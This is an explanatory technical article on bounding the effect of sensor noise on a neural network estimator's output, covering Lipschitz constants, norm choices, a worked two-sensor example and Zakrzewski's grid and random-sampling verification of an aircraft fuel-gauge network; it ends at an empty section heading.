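# Bounding the effect of sensor noise on a neural network's output

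## Noise bounds, Lipschitz constants and output intervals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use some networks to estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly, such as the fuel in a tank or the charge left in a battery, from sensors that measure something related. Sensor errors pass through the network into the estimate. If an engineer can state lower and upper limits for each sensor's error, they can carry those limits through the network to calculate lower and upper limits for its output. These output limits hold for every combination of sensor errors within the stated limits, which an average error measured on test data cannot guarantee.

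### The network and its readings

In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, data pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies its list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed list of numbers (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The last layer usually leaves the activation out. In the notation of Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, lightly adapted, a network with one hidden layer is

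f(z) = W₂ σ(W₁z + c₁) + c₂,

where z is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, c₁ and c₂ the biases and σ the activation. A deeper network repeats the inner step. A common activation is the ReLU, max(0, t), which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. Without activations the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and finding the range of the output would be a school exercise. With ReLUs the network is piecewise linear: it follows one linear formula in one region of inputs and another formula in the next, and a large network has a great many regions.

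An estimator is a function, here a network, that turns sensor readings into an estimate of an unmeasured quantity. Take a fuel tank that can tilt. Its state x consists of the amount of fuel and the angles of the tank. The measurement model ψ gives the readings ψ(x) that noise-free sensors would show in that state, and the actual readings are

z = ψ(x) + ζ,

with ζ standing for the noise, one number per sensor. The quantity the engineer wants is φ(x), in this case the amount of fuel. The network receives z and returns f(z), and the hope is that f(z) comes close to φ(x).

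### Noise known only by its limits

The usual next step in statistics is to give ζ a probability distribution. To find that distribution, a technician calibrates the sensor by measuring the same quantities many times with it and with a far more accurate instrument, and recording how often each size of error occurs. Kreinovich's *Data Analytics Beyond Traditional Probabilistic Approach to Uncertainty* describes two situations in which nobody does this. Sometimes no better instrument exists, as with the Hubble telescope. Far more often, a better one exists but costs too much to use on cheap mass-produced sensors. In an earlier paper, Kreinovich put the usual cost of calibrating a sensor at ten times the cost of the sensor. Without calibration, the only information available about the error is the manufacturer's upper limit on its size.

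Limits on a measurement can also come from rounding or from the instrument's accuracy. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2007) point out in *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* that a value written to two decimals, such as 12.64, conventionally stands for anything between 12.635 and 12.645. If the instrument is accurate to within 0.03, the same value stands for the interval from 12.61 to 12.67. They take such an interval to mean that the true value certainly lies inside it, without indicating where. A noise bound is a pair of limits on a sensor's error in the same sense.

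Full confidence in a noise bound is an assumption, and it can be wrong. Ferson and colleagues warn that the number after a plus-or-minus sign is sometimes a standard deviation, which errors routinely exceed, and that an instrument may be out of calibration. A proof that starts from a false noise bound is still valid, but it no longer applies to the instrument. Bounds that engineers infer from data need the same caution. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), which concerns drivers of partly automated cars, looks for the smallest noise bounds under which a fitted model can account for every recorded measurement. It keeps the measurement bound at or above half a quantization step, where a full step is the gap between neighbouring values on the recording scale. Such bounds fit the recorded data by construction, but the next measurement may still exceed them.

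When only the limits on each sensor's error are known, treating every error within them as equally likely and the sensors as independent can understate the possible total error. Kreinovich gives the example of adding n readings, each of which shows 0 and may be off by as much as 1. The true sum can lie anywhere from −n to n, but under these assumptions its standard deviation is √(n/3). With a hundred sensors, six standard deviations come to about 35, while the true sum could be 100. This happens because independent errors mostly cancel, but errors with a common cause, such as a temperature that affects every sensor alike, may not.

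Worst-case errors can affect a neural network's output much more than random errors of the same size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used an optimization procedure to find the most harmful changes to the pixels, and changes of typical size 0.058 made the network misread every training image. With random noise of size 0.1 the network misread none of those images, and with random noise of size 0.3 it misread 5% of them. A trial with random noise can therefore miss the worst combination of errors entirely. The experiment does not measure how often such a combination would arise by accident in an ordinary sensor, where errors are not chosen to do harm.

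Control engineers have worked with noise of this kind since the late 1960s, under the name "unknown but bounded". Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, assumed errors "completely unknown except for bounds on their magnitude or energy", where energy is roughly the sum of squares over time. Schweppe wanted to track an evasive target. The algorithm produced an ellipsoid that always contained the true state, instead of a single best guess, and recomputed it as readings came in. Schweppe admitted that nobody had yet evaluated how well the algorithm performed. Witsenhausen (1968), in *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, studied the set of all states compatible with the observed outputs when the disturbances lie in known sets.

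In the probabilistic approach, a probability density over states contains all the information in the readings. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) explained that when noise is unknown but bounded, the set of states consistent with the readings and the noise limits replaces that density. For example, if two gauges are each accurate to within 0.1 and read 1.1 and 0.9, the only possible value is 1.0. The set is seldom so simple for systems that change over time. Bertsekas and Rhodes found that limits that apply separately at each instant, which they considered the more important case in practice, generally produce a set with no short description. They enclosed this set in an ellipsoid, which also includes some impossible states.

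These results were all for linear systems. Kieffer, Jaulin and Walter (2002) extended the guarantee to nonlinear systems, to their knowledge for the first time, in *Guaranteed recursive non‐linear state bounding using interval analysis*. More recently, *Divide and Discard* (2026) is about computing such enclosures quickly and tightly, and *The Invariant Zonotopic Set-Membership Filter for State Estimation on Groups* (2025) describes unknown-but-bounded noise as one of the two main ways to model uncertainty, alongside probability. If the noise is unbounded, guarantees can hold only with high probability, as in *Beyond Bounded Noise* by Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026).

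### How far the output moves, and how far it is from the truth

The classical methods construct the estimate from the noise bounds. With a neural network the order is different. Training has already fixed f, and someone then asks what the noise can do to it. This can mean either of two things. One is how far noise can push the output from the value it would have had with perfect readings. The other is how far the output can lie from the true quantity. The triangle inequality connects them:

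|f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x)| ≤ |f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))| + |f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)|.

The left side is the estimation error. The term |f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))| is the effect of the noise, and bounding it requires only the network, the noise bounds and the set of possible noise-free readings. The term |f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)| is the network's error on noise-free readings. Bounding it also requires the measurement model and the true target, over every state in which the device will operate.

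A small noise effect is easy to achieve and does not by itself make an estimate accurate. A fuel gauge that ignores its sensors and always shows "half full" is unaffected by noise but can be wrong by half a tank. Kreinovich also notes that even when f expresses the exact relation between the measured quantities and the desired one, the estimate is generally inaccurate because the readings are.

### The Lipschitz constant

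The simplest tool for the effect of noise takes its name from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A number K is a Lipschitz constant for f if

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs u and v, where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them. Moving the input by a distance d then moves the output by at most Kd. The smallest number with this property is "the" Lipschitz constant, and any larger one is an upper bound on it. Put u = z + ζ and v = z, for any input z, and the basic result follows at once:

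|f(z + ζ) − f(z)| ≤ K‖ζ‖.

If the noise-free readings are z and the noise has size at most r, the output lies between f(z) − Kr and f(z) + Kr. This output interval is sound, meaning that no allowed noise can take the output outside it, but it may be conservative, meaning wider than the true range. Because distance is the same in both directions, an operator who sees only noisy readings can put the same margin Kr around the displayed output and be sure that the noise-free output lies within it. Subtracting a constant from each reading can make uneven error limits symmetric. For example, if a sensor's error lies between −0.05 and 0.15, subtracting 0.05 from each reading leaves an error of at most 0.1 in either direction.

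The bound depends on the Lipschitz constant K. For a differentiable function with a single output, K is the greatest length of the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, but these take up a negligible part of the input space, so *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses the same formula. The paper also proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so an efficient method for networks in general is unlikely to exist.

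An upper bound is much easier to compute, one layer at a time. For two inputs u and v to the same layer, the bias cancels in the difference, (Wu + c) − (Wv + c) = W(u − v), so the constant of the matrix step is the norm of W, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives this derivation for a family of vector norms. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of successive steps gives an upper bound for the whole network, so the product of the matrix norms is a valid K for a ReLU network.

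The same method works for other activations. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, Luo and colleagues prove a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, where Scaman and Virmaux had used 1. The older value still gives a valid bound, but each sigmoid layer makes that bound four times looser.

Szegedy and colleagues used the product of norms in 2013 and called it conservative. It has lasted because it takes little computation, and *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) still describes controlling such products as the mainstream way to control a network's sensitivity to its input.

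### Boxes, balls and the factor √m

The size of the noise, ‖ζ‖, depends on how one measures the length of a list of numbers. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares. The max-norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Suppose there are m sensors and each can err by at most b. The possible noise vectors then fill a box with sides of length 2b. In the max-norm they have size at most b. In the 2-norm,

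‖ζ‖₂ = √(ζ₁² + … + ζₘ²) ≤ √(mb²) = b√m,

and the noise reaches that size when every sensor errs by the full b at once. The factor is 1.41 for two sensors and 100 for ten thousand. It is also the factor that appears when Fazlyab and colleagues convert a 2-norm Lipschitz constant into one for inputs measured in the max-norm.

The 2-norm bound encloses the box in a ball that touches the box's corners and extends past its faces. The ball therefore includes noise that cannot happen, such as one sensor off by b√m while all the others are exact. How much this widens the output interval depends on the network. For a plain average of m readings, the interval is no wider, because the worst case is every sensor erring by b in the same direction, which is a corner of the box. For a network that uses only one sensor, the interval is √m times too wide.

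Real sensors also differ in their units and limits, and a distance that mixes volts with degrees has no clear meaning. The remedy is to divide each reading by its noise bound before measuring distances, and scale up the first weight matrix to compensate. Every sensor then has b = 1.

### Two sensors, worked in full

Let two sensors measure the same quantity x, so that ψ(x) = (x, x) and φ(x) = x. The true value is 1 and each sensor can err by at most 0.1. The estimator is a network with two ReLUs and no biases:

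f(z) = 0.5·ReLU(z₁ + z₂) − 0.5·ReLU(z₁ − z₂).

The network's first weight matrix W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its second, W₂, is the single row (0.5, −0.5). Near the true value, z₁ + z₂ is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If z₁ is the lower reading, the ReLU of z₁ − z₂ is zero and the output is the average of the two readings. Otherwise the output is 0.5(z₁ + z₂) − 0.5(z₁ − z₂), which equals z₂.

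The exact range takes no machinery. Raising either reading never lowers the output, so the lowest output comes from the readings (0.9, 0.9) and the highest from (1.1, 1.1). The output runs from 0.90 to 1.10. Here is how four Lipschitz calculations compare with it:

| Calculation | K | Largest noise | Output interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range over the box | – | – | [0.90, 1.10] | 0.20 |
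| 2-norm, product of spectral norms | 1 | 0.141 | [0.859, 1.141] | 0.283 |
| 2-norm, product of Frobenius norms | 1.414 | 0.141 | [0.80, 1.20] | 0.40 |
| Max-norm, true constant | 1 | 0.1 | [0.90, 1.10] | 0.20 |
| Max-norm, product of layer norms | 2 | 0.1 | [0.80, 1.20] | 0.40 |

The spectral norm of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector in the 2-norm. W₁ lengthens every vector by a factor of √2, so its spectral norm is √2. The spectral norm of W₂ is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.707, and the product of the two norms is 1. The true 2-norm constant is also 1, because that is the greatest length the network's gradient reaches. The gradient is (0.5, 0.5), of length 0.707, where the network averages, and (0, 1), of length 1, where it returns z₂. Where the sum z₁ + z₂ is negative, the length is 0.707 or 0. The product matches the true constant here by luck. Scaman and Virmaux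 show that the product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction to which the next layer responds most. In this network a change in z₂ alone meets this condition, but in larger networks these directions tend not to line up.

So K is as small as it can be, and the interval is still about 40% too wide. The reason is the ball. Its radius is 0.1 × √2 = 0.141, and it contains the readings (1, 0.859), for which the network does return 0.859. But those readings need an error of 0.141 in one sensor, and its limit is 0.1. The upper end, 1.141, is out of reach even for readings in the ball, where the output never exceeds 1.10. A Lipschitz constant is one number for all directions, and the steep response to a fall in z₂ widens the interval upwards as well. (Strictly, the ends should round outward, to 0.858 and 1.142, so that rounding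 does not cut off a sliver of the interval and spoil the guarantee.)

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easier to compute than the spectral norm and never smaller. It is 2 for W₁ and 0.707 for W₂, which gives K = 1.414, so the noise can move the output by at most 1.414 × 0.141 = 0.20. This interval is wider than necessary because the ball includes noise that cannot occur and the Frobenius norm overstates how much the weights can stretch the noise.

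In the max-norm, the noise has size at most 0.1, and the inputs within that distance form exactly the original box. Errors of at most 0.1 in each reading can change a linear function by at most 0.1 times the sum of its absolute slopes, so this sum replaces the gradient's length in computing the Lipschitz constant. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 where the network averages and 0 + 1 = 1 where it returns z₂, and no region has a larger sum. The true max-norm constant is therefore 1, and the resulting interval is exact.

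Finding that constant, however, requires checking the gradient in every region, which is infeasible for a large network. Multiplying the layers' norms avoids this search but here gives a constant twice as large. The max-norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 2 for W₁ and 1 for W₂. The norm of W₁ is 2 because sensor errors of 0.1 can change either z₁ + z₂ or z₁ − z₂ by 0.2. They cannot change both by that much at once, since the sum changes most when the sensors err in the same direction and the difference when they err in opposite directions. Reducing each layer to a single number discards this relationship. Methods that carry the box itself through the network, such as interval arithmetic and relaxations, keep more of it.

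When the true value is 1, this network outputs 1 from perfect readings, so the estimation error comes only from the noise and is at most 0.1. When the true value is −1, both readings are negative, so the ReLU of z₁ + z₂ is zero and the output lies between −0.10 and 0 for every allowed noise. This interval is half as wide as the one at 1, but the estimate is off by at least 0.9.

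## An aircraft fuel gauge of 1999: Lipschitz constants on a grid of test points

Fuel shifts in its tank when an aircraft banks, climbs or accelerates, so the level at one point does not show how much fuel there is. In December 1997 Hess, Walker, Radoslaw Zakrzewski and colleagues applied for a patent on a gauge in which a neural network calculates the quantity from the readings of several sensors at one instant. Flight software that contained a neural network was hard to certify. Zakrzewski's US patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, filed in December 1999 and granted in October 2002, describes a procedure for calculating guaranteed limits on such a network's output and on its error.

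Neural networks had a reputation for unpredictable behaviour. Zakrzewski attributed this to people confusing training, which can end differently each time, with the operation of a trained network, whose weights are fixed. A trained feedforward network always gives the same output for the same readings. So does a lookup table, which stores values and interpolates between them, and the aviation industry already accepted lookup tables. A table for five variables with 21 grid points along each has more than four million entries, while a network with five inputs and 30 hidden neurons has 211 adjustable numbers.

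The table's one advantage is that an inspector can read the output's limits from its entries, because an interpolated value always lies between the lowest and highest stored values around it. A network's weights do not show its limits in this way. Zakrzewski argued that if someone could calculate these limits, a network should be no harder to certify than a table.

### Why the readings do not form a box

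Zakrzewski gives two reasons why checking the network on the whole input box, from the lowest to the highest value of every sensor reading, does not work for a fuel gauge. First, the readings of redundant sensors are correlated. If the tank is level and one pressure sensor lies under a metre of fuel, another at the same height cannot be dry. Most of the box therefore consists of combinations that no tank can produce, and training gives no reason to expect sensible outputs there. Second, there is no correct answer to compare the output with, because an arbitrary list of noisy readings does not correspond to any one amount of fuel.

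The two-sensor network of the previous section is a small example of this. If the true value x lies between 1 and 2, the noise-free readings (x, x) fill only the diagonal of a square. At the corner (2, 1) the network returns 1, but no value of x gives those readings without noise, so there is no correct output to compare it with.

Zakrzewski's solution is to put the box around the state of the tank instead. The example in the patent has five state variables: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface above a reference point, the fuel temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. These can change independently, so their ranges do form a box, R. A computer simulation of the tank supplies both the measurement model ψ, which gives pressures, temperatures, accelerations and the travel times of ultrasonic pulses, and the true target φ, the mass of fuel. Feeding the simulated readings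 to the network gives a function of the state,

F(x) = f(ψ(x)),

which has the same domain as φ(x). Comparing F with φ over R is then the same kind of problem as comparing a network with a lookup table that it is meant to replace. Zakrzewski had a method for that problem, the subject of a conference paper, *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001), and presented the conversion in another, *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002).

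The method evaluates F at a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to bound its values between grid points. The method requires constants K_f for the network and K_ψ for the measurement model.

### Three formulas for K_f

Zakrzewski assumes a network with one hidden layer of p neurons, f(z) = W₂ σ(W₁z + c₁) + c₂. Multiplying the constants of the successive steps, with s for the steepest slope of the activation and ‖·‖ for the spectral norm, gives

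K_f = s ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

For the logistic sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), s is again 1/4, because the slope σ(1 − σ) is greatest where σ = 1/2. The hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, has slope 1 − tanh²(t), which is greatest at t = 0, so s = 1. Zakrzewski was already using the sharper sigmoid constant of 1/4 in 1999, which Scaman and Virmaux did not use in 2018.

The spectral norm causes a practical difficulty. Computing it means finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, usually with an iterative routine, and an aviation authority might want that routine certified too. The Frobenius norm needs no such routine, and

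K_f = s ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖_F

is also valid. Zakrzewski warns that it can overestimate the spectral norm by a factor of √p. That worst case arises when the neurons respond equally strongly to mutually perpendicular changes in the readings, which is possible only with at least as many sensors as neurons. With m sensors and m smaller than p, the factor cannot exceed √m. For 30 neurons and nine sensors it is at most 3, not 5.5.

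A third formula treats the neurons one at a time. Let r_k be the list of weights leading into neuron k (a row of W₁), and w_k the weight leading out of it. A change of size d in the readings changes the neuron's input by at most ‖r_k‖ d, its output by at most s times that, and the network's output by a further factor |w_k|. Adding up the neurons gives

K_f = s (|w₁| ‖r₁‖ + … + |w_p| ‖r_p‖).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is never larger than the Frobenius version, but it can be larger or smaller than the spectral version. For the two-sensor network it is 0.5 × 1.414 + 0.5 × 1.414 = 1.414, while the spectral formula gives 1. The order reverses for a network with s = 1 in which one neuron has incoming weights (0.1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and the other has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 0.1. There the spectral formula gives 1.005 and the neuron-by-neuron formula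 gives 0.2. The spectral result is larger because that formula pairs the large incoming weight with the large outgoing weight, although they belong to different neurons.

In Zakrzewski's simulation trials, the neuron-by-neuron formula usually gave the lower constant. All three formulas are sound, so it makes sense to compute each one and keep the smallest constant, as Zakrzewski recommends.

These constants hold for every input. Within a small region, most neurons stay away from the steepest part of their curve, and a local Lipschitz constant can replace s with each neuron's steepest slope in that region. For instance, a hyperbolic-tangent neuron whose input stays above 2 has a slope of at most 0.071. Each region needs a new calculation. A local constant used to bound the effect of noise must also hold for every reading the noise can produce, because noise can push readings beyond the noise-free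 range.

### From the network to the tank

Zakrzewski stores the measurement model ψ as a set of lookup tables, one per sensor, which makes its steepest slopes easy to find. Within a cell of a table, the interpolated value changes linearly along any line parallel to an axis, and its slope is never steeper than that of the steepest cell edge parallel to that line. An edge's slope is the difference between the stored values at its ends divided by its length. The square root of the sum of the squares of these steepest edge slopes, one for each state variable, is a Lipschitz constant for that sensor within the cell. Combining the sensors' constants in the same way gives K_ψ.

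For any two states u and v in the cell,

|F(u) − F(v)| ≤ K_f ‖ψ(u) − ψ(v)‖ ≤ K_f K_ψ ‖u − v‖,

so K_F = K_f K_ψ is a Lipschitz constant for the whole chain from state to estimate.

This product can be far larger than necessary, and for a good gauge it usually is. If the acceleration increases while the fuel surface stays where it is, every submerged pressure sensor gives a higher reading. The mass of fuel is unchanged, and a well-trained network combines the pressures with the measured acceleration so that its output hardly changes. K_ψ includes the full change in the readings, and multiplying by K_f treats the network as responding to that change as strongly as it responds to any change of the same size. K_F therefore does not account for the cancellation that makes the gauge useful.

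### Intersecting cones

Once K_F is known, the procedure divides the state box into small rectangular cells and evaluates F at every corner. It must then bound F between the corners, and with a single state variable a drawing is enough to do this.

Suppose two neighbouring test points are 0.1 apart, F equals 5.0 at the first and 5.1 at the second, and K_F is 2. The graph of F can rise or fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so to the right of the first point it must stay inside a widening cone. At the second point, this cone extends from 4.8 to 5.2. Another cone widens to the left from the second point. The graph must lie in both cones, which intersect in a parallelogram whose highest point is 5.15 and lowest is 4.95. These bounds equal the average of F at the two test points, 5.05, plus or minus K_F times half the distance between them.

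A cell with n state variables has 2ⁿ corners and as many cones. Finding the highest point of their intersection is then an optimization problem, and Zakrzewski replaces it with an average. If y_j is the value of F at corner j, and D_j the distance from that corner to a state x somewhere in the cell, then

|F(x) − y_j| ≤ K_F D_j

for every corner. Averaging these inequalities shows that F(x) differs from the mean corner value ȳ by at most K_F times the mean distance from x to the corners. The mean distance is greatest when x is itself a corner. If D_max denotes that greatest value, then

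ȳ − K_F D_max ≤ F(x) ≤ ȳ + K_F D_max

for every state in the cell.

Zakrzewski describes the averaging as taking the intersection of the cones. Averaging gives the same limits as the intersection when there is one variable, but looser limits when there are more. In a square cell of side 1, D_max is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1.414)/4 = 0.854. If the four corner values are equal, the cones meet above the centre of the square, which is 0.707 from each corner, so averaging makes the margin 21% too wide. For a five-dimensional cell with equal sides, the corresponding distances are 1.52 and 1.12, and the margin is 36% too wide. This excess is modest, and acceptable because a programmer can check the formula by hand.

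### What a finer grid cures

Noise enters as a separate term. If each sensor's error has a lower and an upper limit, let ζ_max be the square root of the sum of the squares of the larger limits, ignoring signs. No allowed noise vector is longer than this, so noise can move the output by at most K_f ζ_max. The output interval for a cell becomes

ȳ ± (K_F D_max + K_f ζ_max),

and the lowest and highest ends over all cells are limits for the whole state box. Zakrzewski explicitly declines to treat the noise as random. The limits cover the worst case, in which the errors combine to do the most harm.

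The same procedure gives limits on the estimation error, with F(x) − φ(x) in place of F(x). That difference can grow no faster than K_F + K_φ, where K_φ is a Lipschitz constant for the true target. The patent contains no numerical results for an actual tank, but the two-sensor network is small enough to run the procedure by hand. Let x lie between 1 and 2, and let each sensor again err by at most 0.1. The spectral formula gives K_f = 1. Raising x by 1 raises both readings by 1, a distance of 1.414, so K_ψ and K_F are both 1.414. The target is x itself, so K_φ = 1. On perfect readings the network makes no error, and the mean error at the corners is zero in every cell. The error limit is then 2.414 times half the grid step, plus 1 × 0.1 × √2 for the noise:

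| Grid step | Test points | Grid term | Noise term | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.1207 | 0.1414 | 0.2621 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.0121 | 0.1414 | 0.1535 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.0012 | 0.1414 | 0.1426 |

The true worst error is 0.1. The grid term, K_F D_max, shrinks in proportion to the grid step, so a finer grid can reduce it as far as the available computation allows. As Zakrzewski points out, a finer grid doesn't change K_f ζ_max. Most of that term is a real effect of the sensors' inaccuracy, which more computation can't remove. The remaining 0.0414 is looseness from enclosing the box of possible noise in a ball. A smaller K_f or a different norm would tighten the bound.

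### Slopes at the corners

The grid term in the example is larger than necessary. The network's output and the true value rise at the same rate, so their difference, the error, is constant, but the calculation allows it to change at a rate of 2.414. Zakrzewski says the limits from the cones alone may be "overly conservative" and derives tighter ones from the slopes of the error at the corners.

At each corner, the procedure computes the gradient of F − φ and finds the steepest rise and the steepest fall in any direction that leads into the cell. Let G_max be the steepest rise over all corners. The slope can change on the way from a corner to x, but only at a limited rate. A second set of constants supplies this rate, K′_F for the gradient of F and K′_φ for the gradient of φ. The upper limit on the noise-free error in the cell is then

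ē + G_max D_max + ½ (K′_F + K′_φ) D⁽²⁾,

where ē is the mean error at the corners and D⁽²⁾ is half the sum of the squared sides of the cell. The lower limit has the same form, with the steepest fall in place of G_max and a minus sign before the last term.

The chain rule gives K′_F = K_f K′_ψ + K′_f K_ψ² as the constant for the gradient of F. For the network, K′_f has the same form as K_f, except that ‖W₁‖ is squared and the activation's largest second derivative, s′, replaces its largest slope: K′_f = s′ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖². For the logistic function, s′ is √3/18, about 0.096, and for the hyperbolic tangent it is 4√3/9, about 0.77. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so this refinement does not apply to ReLU networks as it stands.

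The refinement can make the margin much smaller. Suppose F and φ depend on one state variable and both have slopes of up to 1, while their difference has a slope of at most 0.02 at the test points, and K′_F + K′_φ = 0.5. With a grid step of 0.1, the cones give a margin of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The slopes give 0.02 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.00225, which is more than forty times smaller. The second term, which accounts for the changing slope, falls with the square of the step. The refinement cannot reduce K_f ζ_max, which the procedure still adds at the end.

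### A guarantee about a simulated tank

All these limits compare the network with the functions ψ and φ in the simulation. If the simulation describes the tank wrongly, a network trained on its data will be wrong too, and the procedure will not reveal it. The guarantee covers the real gauge only if the tank's true state lies inside the box R and every actual reading z satisfies

ζ_lo ≤ z − ψ(x) ≤ ζ_up,

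where ζ_lo and ζ_up are the lists of lower and upper noise limits. Zakrzewski's remedy for an inaccurate model is to widen these limits until they cover the modelling error as well as the sensor error. In the two-sensor example, a model that might be off by 0.05 for each sensor would raise each limit from 0.1 to 0.15 and the noise term from 0.141 to 0.212.

Wider noise limits absorb errors in ψ, the predicted readings, but not errors in φ. If the simulated tank holds 1% less than the real one at the same fuel height, the simulated mass is 1% too low however accurate the sensors are, and the error limit needs a separate allowance. Both corrections require knowing how wrong the model can be. Zakrzewski accepts that certifying the network may therefore mean certifying the simulation and the physical sensors too.

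The lookup tables also only approximate the physics. The patent does not analyze this error, on the grounds that the industry understands and accepts such tables. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, count replacing the measurement model with a table among the method's simplifying assumptions. Zakrzewski also assumes exact arithmetic and leaves rounding errors to the certification process, expecting them to matter little.

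In some flight conditions the model fails for a more basic reason. *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, a later patent for the same kind of gauge, explains that a single set of readings does not determine the state of the tank while the aircraft is changing its attitude. The network in that patent therefore also receives earlier readings. Verification must then cover many more variables, which makes a grid of test points much less practical.

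### The number of test points

If each of n state variables has N intervals, the grid has (N + 1)ⁿ points. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, worked out what this means for N = 20, which is rather coarse, on a computer that performs 20 million evaluations per second:

| State variables | Test points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 × 10⁶ | 0.2 seconds |
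| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

(Zakrzewski does not give the time for five variables, but it follows from the same speed.) The fuel gauge falls well within the first row, and Zakrzewski says a million to ten million points is typical for it. Even at that size, halving every step takes the five-variable grid from 21⁵ to 41⁵ points, about 28 times as many, but only halves K_F D_max. Zakrzewski suggests refining only some of the variables and reusing results that neighbouring cells share, which reduces the computation without changing how it grows.

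The number of sensors does not enter the exponent, because the single term K_f ζ_max bounds the effect of the noise in all of them at once. A grid over the noise would need one dimension per sensor, which would be infeasible. Avoiding that grid is the method's main saving in computation, but it makes the noise term loose.

### Random test points instead

For problems with more state variables, Zakrzewski proposed replacing the grid with random sampling. *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), a conference paper, and the patent application of the same period describe the method. The engineer fixes the acceptable error in advance, draws M states at random and checks the network at each. If the network's error exceeds the acceptable error at any of these states, the network fails. Otherwise, the engineer can draw a conclusion about p, the probability that the network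 would exceed the acceptable error at a randomly drawn state (p no longer denotes the number of neurons).

The calculation is short. If p were ε or more, the chance of M draws without a failure would be at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. To make this no larger than a chosen δ requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

which for small ε is about ln(1/δ)/ε. Neither the number of state variables nor the Lipschitz constants appear in the formula. With ε and δ both at one in a billion, M is about 2 × 10¹⁰. At a microsecond per evaluation, that takes less than six hours on one processor. The standard formula for estimating a probability by sampling, the Chernoff bound, would call for about 10¹⁹ draws and more than 300,000 years. It allows for any number of observed failures, and Zakrzewski's saving comes from considering only the case in which there are none.

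The engineer gives up certainty, because the network may still fail in some small region that every draw missed, and nothing limits how badly. The number δ is the chance that a network with a failure probability of ε or more would have passed the test by luck, not the probability that the network is unsafe. Calculating the probability of failure itself requires assuming how likely each value of p was before the test. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, then after M draws without a failure, the probability of a failure at the next draw is 1/(M + 2).

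The result also depends on the distribution from which the states are drawn. Zakrzewski concedes that having to assume this distribution may be a weakness, but replies that every statistical reliability calculation in aviation makes assumptions of this kind. Sidrane and colleagues argue that the safety claim no longer holds if the assumed distribution is even slightly wrong. The problem is worse when only a sensor's error limits are known, because drawing random noise along with the states would require a distribution for the noise too. Random noise can also miss a harmful combination that an optimization procedure finds every time, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with digits.

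Zakrzewski had two arguments for regulators who were used to deterministic proof. First, the simulation only approximates the aircraft, and its error is usually known only in statistical terms, so a further uncertainty of one in a billion would not change the nature of the evidence. Second, an occasional bad output from the network could count as measurement noise, which the rest of the system already filters. The first argument is fair, but it supports sampling only when the modelling error is larger than the uncertainty that sampling adds.

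Zakrzewski takes the reliability required of aircraft systems as the target, which is one failure in a billion flight hours. A network that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so its failure probability per run must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ (the patent application gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake). Confirming this with δ at one in a billion would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ draws, or more than twenty years at a microsecond each. The limit per run could be much higher if harm required several failures in a row and those failures were independent. But successive readings come from nearly the same state, and Zakrzewski acknowledges that a network that has just failed is likely to fail again.

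Sampling has little advantage over the grid for the fuel gauge. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a million, with δ also set to one in a million, takes about 14 million draws. That is more than the number of points the grid needs for five state variables, and the grid's limits hold without exception. Sampling becomes attractive when the state has ten or more variables, or when the Lipschitz constants are so large that a grid small enough to compute gives useless limits.

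### Other networks on the same grid

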